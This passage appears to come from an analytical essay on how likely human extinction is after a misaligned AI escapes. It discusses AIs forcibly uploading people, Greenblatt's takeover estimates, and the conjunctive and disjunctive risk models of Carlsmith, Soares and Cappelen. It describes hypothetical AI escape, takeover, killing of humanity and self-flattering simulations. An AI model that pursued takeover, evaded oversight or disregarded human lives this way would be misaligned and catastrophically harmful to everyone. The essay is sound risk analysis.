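In the third proposal, the AI has already taken control and uploads people itself. If it has a slight reason to keep people, uploading could be the way that takes the fewest resources. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach, compared with at most a billionth for preserving Earth. These are rough guesses, and he thinks uploads could need even less.

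The saving comes mostly from avoiding delay. The AI would lose a trillionth by waiting about two days and a billionth by waiting about five years. It would need to protect people with bodies while its factories spread across their planet, but it could store uploads until the construction is over and run them anywhere.

On the hardware in the LessWrong essay, an upload would use about 140,000 times as much power as a human body. Running all 8.3 billion people this way would take around 116,000 terawatts, nearly as much as all the sunlight that Earth absorbs. Greenblatt is presumably imagining much more efficient computers, which are physically plausible because a living brain uses only about 20 watts. The AI could also reduce power use by running everyone at a thousandth of normal speed, which they wouldn't notice.

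An AI with a very faint preference for human survival would be more likely to act on it if it could upload people. But uploading also gives an AI that would otherwise have kept people's bodies alive an option that uses fewer resources, and many of those people would hate it. An AI trying to save resources might also make less faithful copies. A reader of Greenblatt's notes expects that an AI whose developers had partly taught it to care about humans would most likely fill its computers with crude simulated people who praised it around the clock. These would be more like the diary-trained language model than like any of us.

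### Whether uploaded people have survived

If extinction means the death of every human, then whether a world of uploads counts as extinction depends on whether uploading kills people. Greenblatt proposes that uploading isn't death if the person agrees to it or would be fine with it on reflection, but is death if they would still object after reflection. Their objection can be to what happens to them after they are uploaded.

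In *Catastrophe*, the American judge and legal scholar Posner (2004) took a harsher view of a related hope, that technology would turn people into nearly immortal "near-gods". He thought this might itself be a form of extinction because a person and a near-god would have so little in common. He wrote that people regard early hominids as a line that died out, "rather than as having become us".

| Case | Greenblatt's rule | Posner's remark, applied to uploads |
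|---|---|---|
| A volunteer becomes a faithful upload | Alive | Probably still human, if continuity of mind is enough |
| An AI uploads someone by force who would accept it on reflection | Alive | Same as above |
| An AI uploads someone by force who would still object | Dead | Same as above |
| Willing uploads redesign themselves beyond recognition | Not extinction | Extinction |

Greenblatt and Posner disagree most clearly in the last row. Greenblatt explicitly doesn't count it as extinction when people make an informed choice to become something inhuman. For Posner, their choice would make no difference. Early hominids could die out in his sense through small changes from one generation to the next, without anyone killing them. His remark is about whether humanity continues as a kind, while Greenblatt's rule is mainly about whether particular people die.

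If an AI uploaded a woman and her neighbour without asking, Greenblatt's rule could count only the woman as dead, because she would have rejected the procedure and her neighbour wouldn't have. That is strange if death is purely physical, but it makes more sense if the rule is meant to track whether people lose what they care about. Asking the woman's upload wouldn't settle whether she would have rejected the procedure, since the AI might have altered the upload to approve.

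An AI might kill a man, preserve his brain, and start running a copy of him a century later. Any upload made with present methods would involve the death of the body, so this case differs mainly in the delay. The delay alone doesn't seem to rule out survival, because people survive long periods of unconsciousness. Under Greenblatt's rule, the answer would again depend on whether the man would accept the arrangement. Under Posner's test, it would depend on how closely the copy resembled him. Neither covers the case where the AI never runs the copy, but it would be odd to say that the man survived just because his brain was preserved.

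The copy also might not have his memories at all. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* describes a survey of 312 neuroscientists, who largely agreed that memories have a lasting physical basis but did not agree on what it is. If the preserving chemicals destroyed a detail that memories depend on, the AI might wake up someone with his temperament but none of his memories.

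Even a perfect copy may not be the same person. If a scanner left the body unharmed, few people would agree to be shot because their copy was already running in the next room, and it is hard to see why being shot before the scan would be any better. Shulman describes the philosopher Derek Parfit's answer, that what matters is psychological continuity, such as overlapping memories and intentions, rather than being the same individual. On that view, losing your body while a copy carries on may be no worse than forgetting last night.

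Most philosophers are less hopeful about this than Parfit's view would suggest. In 2020, about a thousand of them answered a question about whether a person survives having their brain replaced with a digital emulation. Some 54 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies, while just over a quarter favoured survival.

Under Greenblatt's rule, a small minority could make the difference between extinction and survival. If an AI faithfully uploaded everyone and only one person in a million would accept it on reflection, 8,300 people would still count as alive. Someone who thinks uploading always kills would count no survivors. Two forecasters could therefore agree on what the AI did but disagree on whether humanity went extinct. Even if the uploads are people, Cappelen and colleagues would probably not say humanity had survived, because people who exist entirely at an AI's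 discretion have lost their autonomy.

### Whether uploading could arrive in time

The first two proposals require uploads to exist before a misaligned AI takes over. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap suggested that emulation might be feasible by mid-century. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, puts the first human model in the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but he calls this optimistic and allows for a delay of another 20 to 50 years. According to the LessWrong essay, this model would probably be a generic brain that can't learn, which wouldn't preserve any particular person.

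AI is already speeding up part of the work of mapping brains. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer AI methods have cut the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging. But AI can't speed up every stage as much, because tissue takes weeks to prepare and cultured neurons take one to three months to mature.

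The LessWrong essay estimates how long the remaining work would take if general AI already existed. Learning how neurons change would take 3 to 12 months, testing the method on mice 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human another 2 to 4. Some of these steps might overlap, so the total would be about six months if everything goes right, but more likely over a year. Throughout that time, an AI capable of revolutionising neuroscience would already exist. People would need uploads for protection mainly if that AI were misaligned, but then they would be trusting it to copy their brains.

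People might avoid this dilemma by pausing AI development once AI could help with brain research but was still too weak to take over. The pause would have to last the 12 months needed to make an upload. If it had a constant chance of collapsing each month and lasted 12 months on average, it would have a 37 percent chance of lasting that long. By the essay's estimate, $100 million of research beforehand would shorten the work by about a third of a month, which would raise that chance by less than one percentage point.

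The effect of a pause on uploading would also depend on what it banned. Cappelen and colleagues consider a ban on AI more powerful than today's, which would let brain researchers keep their tools. They also consider a ban on all machine learning, which would take away the software that traces neurons, and a ban on artificial computation, which would outlaw the uploads themselves.

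## Whether uncertain steps can support a near-certain conclusion

An escaped AI might fail to take over, spare people for some slight reason, or miss a few of them. Nobody can count on any one of these, but anyone who claims that everyone would almost certainly die also has to show that all the ways of surviving, taken together, are very unlikely to save even a few people.

### Combining the steps

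Let F stand for containment failure, T for takeover and E for extinction. Once containment has failed, a takeover either follows or doesn't, so

P(E|F) = P(T|F) × P(E|T) + P(not-T|F) × P(E|not-T).

Every term assumes containment has already failed. The first product is the chance that a takeover happens and leads to extinction. The second is the chance that everyone dies without a takeover, for instance because an AI releases a disease that outlasts it.

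Suppose an escaped AI has a 60 percent chance of taking over, and that the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if it does and 2 percent if it doesn't. The total chance of extinction is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 31 percent. Even with risks this high, survival is more than twice as likely as extinction.

| Takeover after the escape | Extinction after a takeover | Extinction without a takeover | Extinction after the escape |
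|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 2% | 31% |
| 90% | 90% | 2% | 81% |
| 95% | 95% | 2% | 90% |
| 99% | 97% | 2% | 96% |

For the total probability of extinction to exceed 95 percent, P(T|F) and P(E|T) must each be at least about 95 percent, even if the other is certain. If they are equal, each must be about 97.5 percent. If both were 90 percent, the total would reach only 91 percent even if every failed takeover also killed everyone.

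P(E|T) also contains two steps, since the AI must have no sufficient reason to spare people and must then leave no survivors. That makes three steps after the escape, and each needs a probability of about 98.3 percent for that route to reach 95 percent. Greenblatt estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that small motivations to spare people would be present and sufficient, which alone would limit P(E|T) to about 30 percent.

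P(T|F) also depends on what F means. If F covers every containment failure, P(T|F) is tiny, because none of the escapes of 2026 led to a takeover. The claim is plausible only if F means the escape of a misaligned superintelligence, which nobody has observed. Someone who cites the recent escapes to show that F is likely, and then uses the P(T|F) of a superintelligence, is using F in two different senses.

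### When every step has to hold

The forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model conjunctive if the disaster happens only if several conditions all hold. The disaster is then at most as probable as the least probable condition. The entry's example is Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who in April 2021 split the risk of existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. They concern AIs that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking, and that make plans and understand what power would do for them.

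| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such AIs becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
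| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith didn't treat the figure as precise. When he tried low and high values for the premises, it ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. Both estimates predate ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest. A reader in late 2026 who regards the first two premises as settled as true would get about 10 percent by multiplying his probabilities for the other four.

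If the first four premises in the table hold, misaligned AIs are already doing enormous damage against their developers' wishes. Carlsmith's numbers then put the chance of permanent human disempowerment at 0.4 × 0.95, or 38 percent. Most of his optimism was therefore about whether the world would ever get that far. People might survive permanent disempowerment, so the chance of extinction could be lower still.

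In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5 percent but calls that number much too low. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that the premises should be about whether people reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than whether they avoid one. A world could reach 2070 without a catastrophe and still be unsafe because dangerous AIs are running.

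### When a single failure is enough

In a disjunctive model, any one of several failures causes the disaster, so the disaster is at least as probable as the most likely failure. Soares set out such a model in 2022, after readers had told him that ruin seemed to require an improbable series of events. He thought instead that survival required a series of events and that ruin was the default, with a probability above 90 percent within his readers' lifetimes.

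He listed many things that had to go right. A leading organisation would need a workable plan for using a powerful AI to prevent disaster, and enough of a lead over its rivals to carry it out. Researchers would have to foresee every lethal problem in time to solve it, and solve some of them without a powerful AI to study. Managers would have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure. Governments would have to avoid wrecking the effort, and everyone involved would have to avoid leaking the technology.

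If ten such things must go right and each has an independent 80 percent chance, the chance that people survive is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. Soares acknowledged that the items are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to manage one of them would probably manage others. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be competent, with a 98 percent chance of getting each item right, or incompetent, with a 62 percent chance. The average chance per item is still 80 percent, but the chance of survival rises to about 41 percent. Soares answered that humanity had already shown itself to be incompetent, citing the United States' handling of COVID tests.

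Kruel (2011), in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, had criticised this kind of argument years earlier. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, often said that many separate lines of reasoning supported the danger from AI. Kruel replied with the example of a shopper named Mary. A purchase sounds likely if we list reasons she might buy something, such as hunger, thirst or needing a coffee machine, since any one of these is enough. It sounds less likely if we list what the purchase requires, which is that she has money, wants something and finds the shop open. Kruel thought phrases such as "explosive recursive self-improvement" hid many requirements like these, all of which had to hold.

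One commenter called the choice a false dichotomy, because anyone can describe any such event either way. Suppose Mary buys something if the shop is open, she has money, and she has at least one of three possible needs. The shop has a 90 percent chance of being open, Mary has a 90 percent chance of having money, and each need has a 50 percent chance of arising, all independently. The probability that she buys something is then 0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.5³), or about 71 percent, whether the description begins with the needs or with the requirements.

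The commenter is right about the logic, and Kruel's advice to unpack vague phrases also needs some care. Spelling out what a phrase means lowers its probability only if some of the parts can be true without the others. "Mary owns a dog" implies that she owns an animal, that the animal has a heart, and endless other facts, but listing them doesn't make it any less likely that she owns a dog.

Extinction after an escape can also be described either way. Everyone dies if all three steps after the escape hold, and somebody lives if any one of them fails, leaving aside the small chance of extinction without a takeover. Soares's list is mostly about what has to go right before an escape for people to be safe. Since many things must go wrong after an escape for everyone to die, his argument supports the expectation that a misaligned AI will escape much better than it supports the expectation that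 nobody will survive.

A commenter on Soares's post noticed part of this gap and objected that the list assumed an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. The reply was that human intelligence is easy to surpass. Hardly anyone can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head, and in Go, only about a year passed between the first AI victory over a professional and the last human victory over the best AI. That is a reason to give the missing premise a high probability, but the calculation still has to include that probability.

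Defenders of the argument can make a step more probable by finding several ways it could happen. If heat, a change in the air and deliberate pursuit each had an independent 50 percent chance of killing the last survivors, the chance that at least one would kill them would be 87.5 percent. But all three depend on an AI that is willing to let everyone die, and finding more ways the survivors could die doesn't make that willingness more likely.

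### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps can make almost any conclusion look unlikely. If all five steps of an argument must hold and each is 90 percent likely, the probability that they all hold is 0.9^5, or 59 percent. At 80 percent each, it is about 33 percent. For it to reach 95 percent, each step has to be about 99 percent likely.

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog used this arithmetic in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, wrote a long reply. The blogger named five things that could save humanity:

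- People never build a superintelligence (10 percent).
- Ordinary training makes it safe enough (70 percent).
- Better alignment methods work where ordinary training fails (70 percent).
- A near miss leads people to shut the dangerous AIs down (60 percent).
- The AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20 percent).

Each figure assumes that the earlier hopes have failed. The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6 percent. As with Carlsmith, the low total comes mostly from the early stages. By these figures, the chance of catastrophe once alignment has failed is 32 percent, and if people also fail to shut the AI down, it is 80 percent. The blogger counts permanent disempowerment as catastrophe, so the chance that everyone dies would be lower.

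Harms objects that this reasoning makes the error Yudkowsky described a decade earlier in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. Yudkowsky's example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50 percent chance of passing each. By the following March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

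Yudkowsky thinks people make this mistake mainly because they underestimate the probability of the later steps. They should estimate each step's probability as if all the earlier ones had already happened, and the world may look very different by then. For example, Trump was a stronger candidate after months of winning than he was in August 2015. Even people who know this rule tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through it.

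People also lower their estimate by overlooking other routes to the same outcome and by preferring moderate probabilities to extreme ones. Multiplying these probabilities across enough stages brings the estimate for any outcome close to zero.

The same error could affect estimates of extinction. Suppose one escaped AI in five is overwhelmingly capable, with a 95 percent chance of taking over and a 95 percent chance of being able to kill everyone. The other four are weaker, with chances of 10 and 20 percent. Across all escapes, an AI takes over 27 percent of the time and can kill everyone 35 percent of the time. Multiplying those figures gives a 9 percent chance that an escaped AI takes over and can kill everyone. The correct figure is 20 percent, because the overwhelmingly capable AIs carry out most of the takeovers, so about 73 percent of the AIs that take over can kill everyone.

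However, learning that an AI has won doesn't make every later step more likely. It is good evidence that the AI can kill everyone, but much weaker evidence that it would.

Jeff Kaufman defended the method. Yudkowsky had singled out Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics, or freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities already assumed the earlier stages had succeeded, and that he would like to see more examples before anyone called the approach a fallacy. Another reader partly sided with Yudkowsky, arguing that Kaufman had about 30 stages and hardly anyone could properly adjust each probability for all the stages before it.

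Kaufman has a point, because multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and any mistake lies in the numbers people put in. One famous failure by Silver doesn't show how often the method goes wrong. Yudkowsky advises avoiding it altogether, and the wiki entry *Multiple Stage Fallacy* quotes him calling it "a doomed methodology". But anyone who refuses to assess the steps separately still has to judge the conclusion somehow, and a single overall impression can hide a weak step.

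The blogger knew about the fallacy and had tried to avoid it by making every stage conditional. Harms doubts this was enough. The blogger also appealed to the general uncertainty about each step. Harms thinks this makes little sense for someone already imagining a specific world in which four safeguards have failed. He adds that the list leaves out gradual disempowerment and any dangers nobody has thought of.

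Harms also shows that long lists can exaggerate danger. Suppose someone splits the next century into years and, knowing little about any of them, gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving AI in each. This implies a 63 percent chance of dying out within the century, a result that comes almost entirely from a vague estimate that seemed modest. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* names this error. Soares's list of things that must go right may have the same problem, since it too gets longer whenever somebody thinks of another requirement.

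### Four layers of safety

Cappelen and colleagues instead estimate the risk by asking what could save humanity. People might never build dangerously powerful AI, either because the science proves too hard (a technical plateau) or because humanity bans such systems (a cultural plateau). If neither happens, survival depends on aligning powerful AIs or, failing that, on lasting oversight of the misaligned ones. They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where humanity survives at the first heads and is destroyed if all four land tails.

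Each percentage below is the chance that a layer works if the earlier ones have failed.

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
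| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

The pessimist puts the chance of destruction at 6,561 times the strong optimist's figure. The paper mistakenly describes this as a difference in the chance of survival, which differs only by a factor of about three (99.99 percent against 34 percent). The paper also makes an error in its example of a hesitant pessimist, who gives each layer between a 5 and a 25 percent chance of working. It puts the resulting chance of destruction at 24 to 81 percent. The upper figure is right, but the lower one should be 0.75^4, or about 32 percent. Five layers would give 24 percent.

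"Destroyed" again covers more than extinction, so the probability that nobody survives is lower than the figure in every row. Even with the broader definition, the pessimist's figure is well below 95 percent. To reach 95 percent, each layer would need to have only about a 1.3 percent chance of working.

Cappelen and colleagues argue for a much weaker claim, that the risk is at least 5 percent, and they make a good case for it. Suppose the two plateaus together have an 80 percent chance of saving humanity. Anyone who puts the total risk below 5 percent must then be more than 75 percent confident that alignment or oversight would work if both plateaus failed. Few people have a strong argument for that much confidence.

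But the model includes little about what happens after containment fails. Destruction is certain in the model once all four layers have failed, because the layers are assumed to be the only ways to survive. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, disputes that assumption. The list leaves out a world with many superhuman AIs, some or all of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. People would survive there without a plateau, alignment, or human oversight. Since the list may omit other ways of surviving too, Dung concludes that the model gives only an upper bound on the risk.

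Adding a fifth layer called "anything else" would make the list logically complete, but nobody can estimate the probability of possibilities they haven't thought of. Dung makes the same criticism in reverse of models like Carlsmith's, which list ways to be destroyed and may miss some, so they give a lower bound. He recommends using both kinds of model, partly because a lower bound above the upper bound would show that at least one of them is wrong. This check works only if both estimates cover the same outcome and period, but Carlsmith's stops at 2070 and the four-layer model covers a few thousand years.

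Cappelen and colleagues accept the point in principle and would gladly add a fifth survival story. They give a simple model in which this story could matter a great deal. Suppose each superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving. If there are thousands and they bargain with each other, about a tenth will be aligned, and people survive with roughly a tenth of the world's resources. They add that the AIs might fight instead of bargaining, that misaligned ones might still find it easy to destroy humanity, and that aligned ones might be less capable.

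They still doubt that their estimate is much too high, and compare making it to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. A host who has considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter has covered most of the reasons the friend might not come, though there could always be another.

That works for parties because people have been to so many of them. Nobody has seen a civilisation meet a superintelligence, so nobody knows whether the usual list of outcomes covers most of the cases. Even a missing layer with only a 20 percent chance of working would lower the pessimist's figure from 66 to 52 percent.

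### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

All of these calculations assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why that assumption matters most for extreme probabilities. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument about it is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not-A) × P(not-A).

An argument for a conclusion X gives only P(X|A), the probability of X if the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the disaster if it is, the overall chance of the disaster is just over one in a million. This is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

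Doubt about an argument lowers a very high estimate just as it raises a very low one, as Ord and colleagues note in their work on very low estimates. Suppose extinction is 99 percent likely if the case for it is sound and 30 percent likely if the case is flawed. With a 10 percent chance of a flaw, the total is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 92 percent. For the total to stay above 95 percent, the chance of a flaw has to be below about 6 percent. Reaching the 99.5 percent that Kraus attributes to Yudkowsky would require the chance of a flaw to be no more than 1 percent, even if a sound argument made extinction certain and a flawed one left it at 50 percent.

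That standard is demanding even in fields with data to check against. Ord and colleagues cite a model suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny that leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 percent of statistical results contained errors, and hospital studies in which staff got roughly 1 or 2 percent of drug doses wrong.

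They advise looking separately at an argument's theory, model and calculations. The arithmetic in the case for extinction is usually easy to check, though the mistake with 0.75^4 shows that even a published paper can contain errors. The theory includes the claim that capable agents behave as if they were maximising something. The model includes the assumption that the AI places no value on human lives. Reasonable experts dispute both, so a 1 percent chance of error looks far too low.

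Several independent arguments can support a conclusion more strongly than one. If two each have a 10 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is only 1 percent. Kendiukhov (2025), in *The statement "IABIED" is true*, relies on similar reasoning when he says that the title claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book would hold even if more than 95 percent of the book's specific arguments were wrong. He thinks people must solve many hard and independent problems at once, so the remaining arguments would still be enough. But arguments that share a premise all fail if that premise is false. If ten arguments all assume that the AI is indifferent to people, and that premise has a 10 percent chance of being false, there is at least a 10 percent chance that all ten fail together.

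Harms is very pessimistic, but he thinks a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares "is making an error", because no single book on a controversial subject should make anyone extremely confident. He defends their own confidence by pointing out that they have spent years looking for solutions without finding any. Their lack of success is good evidence that alignment is hard, but much weaker evidence about whether a victorious AI would leave survivors, because that isn't the problem they were trying to solve.

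Doubt of this kind changes confident optimists' estimates even more, in proportion. If there is a 1 percent chance that the strong optimist's four-layer estimate of 0.01 percent is badly wrong, and a 10 percent chance of destruction in that case, the risk rises to about 0.11 percent, eleven times the original figure. The same doubt would hardly change a moderate estimate such as 30 percent.

### Precaution without certainty

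People don't need to be nearly certain of a disaster to take strong precautions against it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) states the rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail and recommended a delay, but managers overruled them. The engineers didn't need to be 95 percent sure of a failure to make that recommendation. NASA's managers claimed to aim for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100.

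Price suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very rough standard for AI. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives an estimate of 2.6 percent, about 260,000 times that rate. He calls even this figure insane and wants the world to do far more to prevent a catastrophe.

One objection is that the rule would forbid almost everything, since anyone can invent a disaster big enough to outweigh a tiny probability. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Price accepts the objection in general but thinks it doesn't apply here, because AI researchers give probabilities that are far from tiny. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* questions those probabilities, and points out that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about an alien invasion. Price answers doubts of this sort by saying that planners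 nearly always have to work with rough and disputed estimates, and that doing nothing is also a choice. He is right that poor estimates don't justify ignoring a danger, but they make it harder to say how much to give up to avoid it.

The size of the probability still matters when a precaution would itself cause deaths. Suppose a long pause in AI development would halve the risk of extinction. If the risk is 2.6 percent, the pause saves about 108 million of today's 8.3 billion people in expectation. If it is 99 percent, the pause saves about 4.1 billion. If the pause also caused 50 million deaths by delaying new medicines, it would be worth it on either estimate, but if it caused a billion, it would be worth it only on the higher one.

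It also matters whether a precaution would work. Kruel compares two dangers. The first has a 70 percent chance of killing everyone, and people have a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing it. The second has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and people have a 10 percent chance of preventing it. Work on the second, less likely danger does about 140 times as much good.

People who apply a rule to one decision at a time can miss a danger that builds up slowly. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (Vredenburgh 2025) raises this problem for the principle that nobody should choose a policy with a sufficient likelihood of very serious harm. As Cappelen and colleagues describe the problem, no single advance in AI may raise the risk by much. If each of 100 new models carried an independent 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, a regulator might reasonably approve each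 one and so accept a total risk of almost 10 percent.

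## Published estimates of the chance of extinction

Hardly anyone has published a probability that everyone would die if a misaligned AI escaped. The closest figures are for the chance of extinction once an AI has taken over. Surveys and forecasting tournaments usually ask whether AI will cause a disaster at all, so the answers depend heavily on how likely respondents think it is that anything will go wrong.

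### Greenblatt's estimate for a takeover

In his September 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would have about a 25 percent chance of causing human extinction and would kill, on average, about half of the people now alive. He counts an outcome as extinction only if the takeover causes every human to die within 300 years.

The 25 percent is roughly the sum of three risks:

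- Industrial expansion kills everyone (15 percent).
- The AIs actively want people dead, or want to change them so drastically that it amounts to death (4 percent).
- The takeover itself kills everyone, in cases where industry wouldn't have (5 percent).

These risks add up to 24 percent. If they are independent, the combined risk is 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 22 percent, but the inputs are too rough for the difference to matter. Greenblatt expects about 35 percent of people to die in the cases without extinction, so the expected death toll is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or 51 percent of people.

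The 15 percent depends on whether the AIs would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else would reward them for it. Greenblatt thinks this is 85 percent likely. He puts the chance that a slight reason wouldn't be enough at 20 percent, but lowers it to 15 because the AIs might care much more than slightly. People would then be protected from industrial expansion in 72 percent of takeovers (0.85 × 0.85) and unprotected in 28 percent. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, so he puts the chance that industry kills a large fraction of humanity at 25 percent, and the chance that it kills everyone at 15 percent.

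Greenblatt doesn't explain the last step, from 25 percent to 15. Perhaps industry kills everyone when the AIs have no reason to spare people, which is 15 percent of the time, and leaves some survivors when they have a reason but it isn't strong enough. This fits his statement that AIs with full power and no such reason would eventually kill everybody. Alternatively, extinction might follow in a fixed share, about 54 percent, of all the unprotected cases. Both readings give the same answer with his inputs but different answers when the inputs change.

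| Change to Greenblatt's inputs | Extinction after a takeover, if AIs with an insufficient reason leave survivors | Extinction after a takeover, if 54% of unprotected cases end in extinction |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 22% | 22% |
| Risk from AIs that want people dead doubles to 8% | 26% | 26% |
| Risk from the takeover itself doubles to 10% | 27% | 27% |
| A slight reason is insufficient 50% of the time, not 15% | 22% | 37% |
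| A slight reason is 50% likely, not 85% | 54% | 37% |
| A slight reason is 10% likely, not 85% | 91% | 54% |

The estimate is most sensitive to the chance that AIs have a slight reason to spare people, which is also the input Greenblatt defends least. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and says he ran out of time to discuss in detail why AIs might have such a reason.

In later comments on the Redwood Research notes, he put the chance that AIs would care enough by themselves at about 35 percent. He also gave a 75 percent chance that trade would supply a reason, provided that the AIs took bargains without contact seriously and nobody offered more for some other outcome. If the two were independent and the conditions held, the chance that at least one applied would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or about 84 percent, close to his original 85 percent. But he agreed that they are correlated, and the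 conditions might not hold, so his later figures imply a lower chance.

In the same comment, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35 percent, and of the chance of something effectively like extinction to about 25 percent. The 25 percent figure seems to cover only industrial expansion. If so, adding the other two risks brings his total to about 32 percent.

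### Christiano, Levin and the commenters

Christiano's 2023 figure of about 50 percent is the probability that a takeover would kill billions of people, whereas Greenblatt's 50 percent is the average share of people who die. Three billion deaths would be enough to count under Christiano's measure, and more than five billion people would survive. Greenblatt's average is compatible with no risk of extinction, if exactly half of humanity is certain to die, or with a 50 percent risk, if either everyone dies or nobody does.

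The critics in the comments are more pessimistic, mostly about the most important input, the chance that the AI would care even slightly. The reader who devised the example of an AI that scores points for stars could not put this chance above 10 to 15 percent. This commenter gave 1 percent to preferences left over from training, 1 percent to bargains with people in worlds where alignment succeeded, and 5 to 10 percent to dealings with aliens. The comment contains no estimate of extinction, but using 10 percent in Greenblatt's calculation gives a 54 to 91 percent chance of extinction.

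The commenter's best argument is that a takeover would be evidence against the kind of care that developers tried to instil. Making an AI care about people in a way that survives superintelligence requires much of alignment to go right, and if it had gone right, the AI probably wouldn't have taken over. A takeover is weaker evidence against stray preferences that nobody intended. Christiano wrote in 2023 that he could see the chance of slight care being as low as 50 percent, but not as low as 10 percent.

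Another commenter thought the chance that niceness would save people was at most about 25 percent, and personally put it much lower. This commenter put the chance that trade would prevent something like death above 1 percent only because the whole analysis might be mistaken. The highest bidder might want a pristine stored copy of humanity, or a zoo designed to its own taste, and might not care whether people go on living as they please.

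John Clark Levin, who replied to Greenblatt on LessWrong in 2026, expects about 89 percent of people to die if an AI takes over. This too is an average death toll, not a probability of extinction. Levin starts from three possible results of superintelligence, which include the good ones:

- Nobody survives, or a tiny fraction of humanity lives on in zoo-like conditions (29 percent).
- Between 1 and 99 percent of people die (8 percent).
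- Fewer than 1 percent die (63 percent).

Levin doesn't show how 89 percent follows, but it does if the first two results always involve a takeover, the third never does, and the second kills half of humanity on average. A takeover would then kill an average of (29 + 4)/37, or 89 percent, of humanity. On the same assumptions, the chance of extinction after a takeover is at most 29/37, or 78 percent, and lower if the zoo scenarios are excluded.

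The calculation does not allow for a takeover that kills hardly anyone, which Greenblatt and Christiano consider quite possible. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, the average would fall to 33/47, or 70 percent.

Levin argues that intermediate death tolls are unlikely because few combinations of ability and intention would produce them. Similarly, most airliner accidents kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill around half. Levin also argues that people who saw the oceans heating up would fight back, so an AI would either lose early or set out to exterminate them. The airliner comparison fits a change to the whole planet better than it fits a war or a pandemic.

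Greenblatt was moderately persuaded by a comparison with coups, which usually kill a small fraction of a country's people. He thinks an AI takeover might do the same. One commenter objected that coup leaders want people to rule over, while an AI doesn't. That difference is real, but it removes only one reason to limit the killing.

### What surveys of AI researchers asked

In the best-known survey of AI researchers, conducted in autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The organisers repeated the survey in 2024 but had not released the results by October 2025, when AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods appeared.

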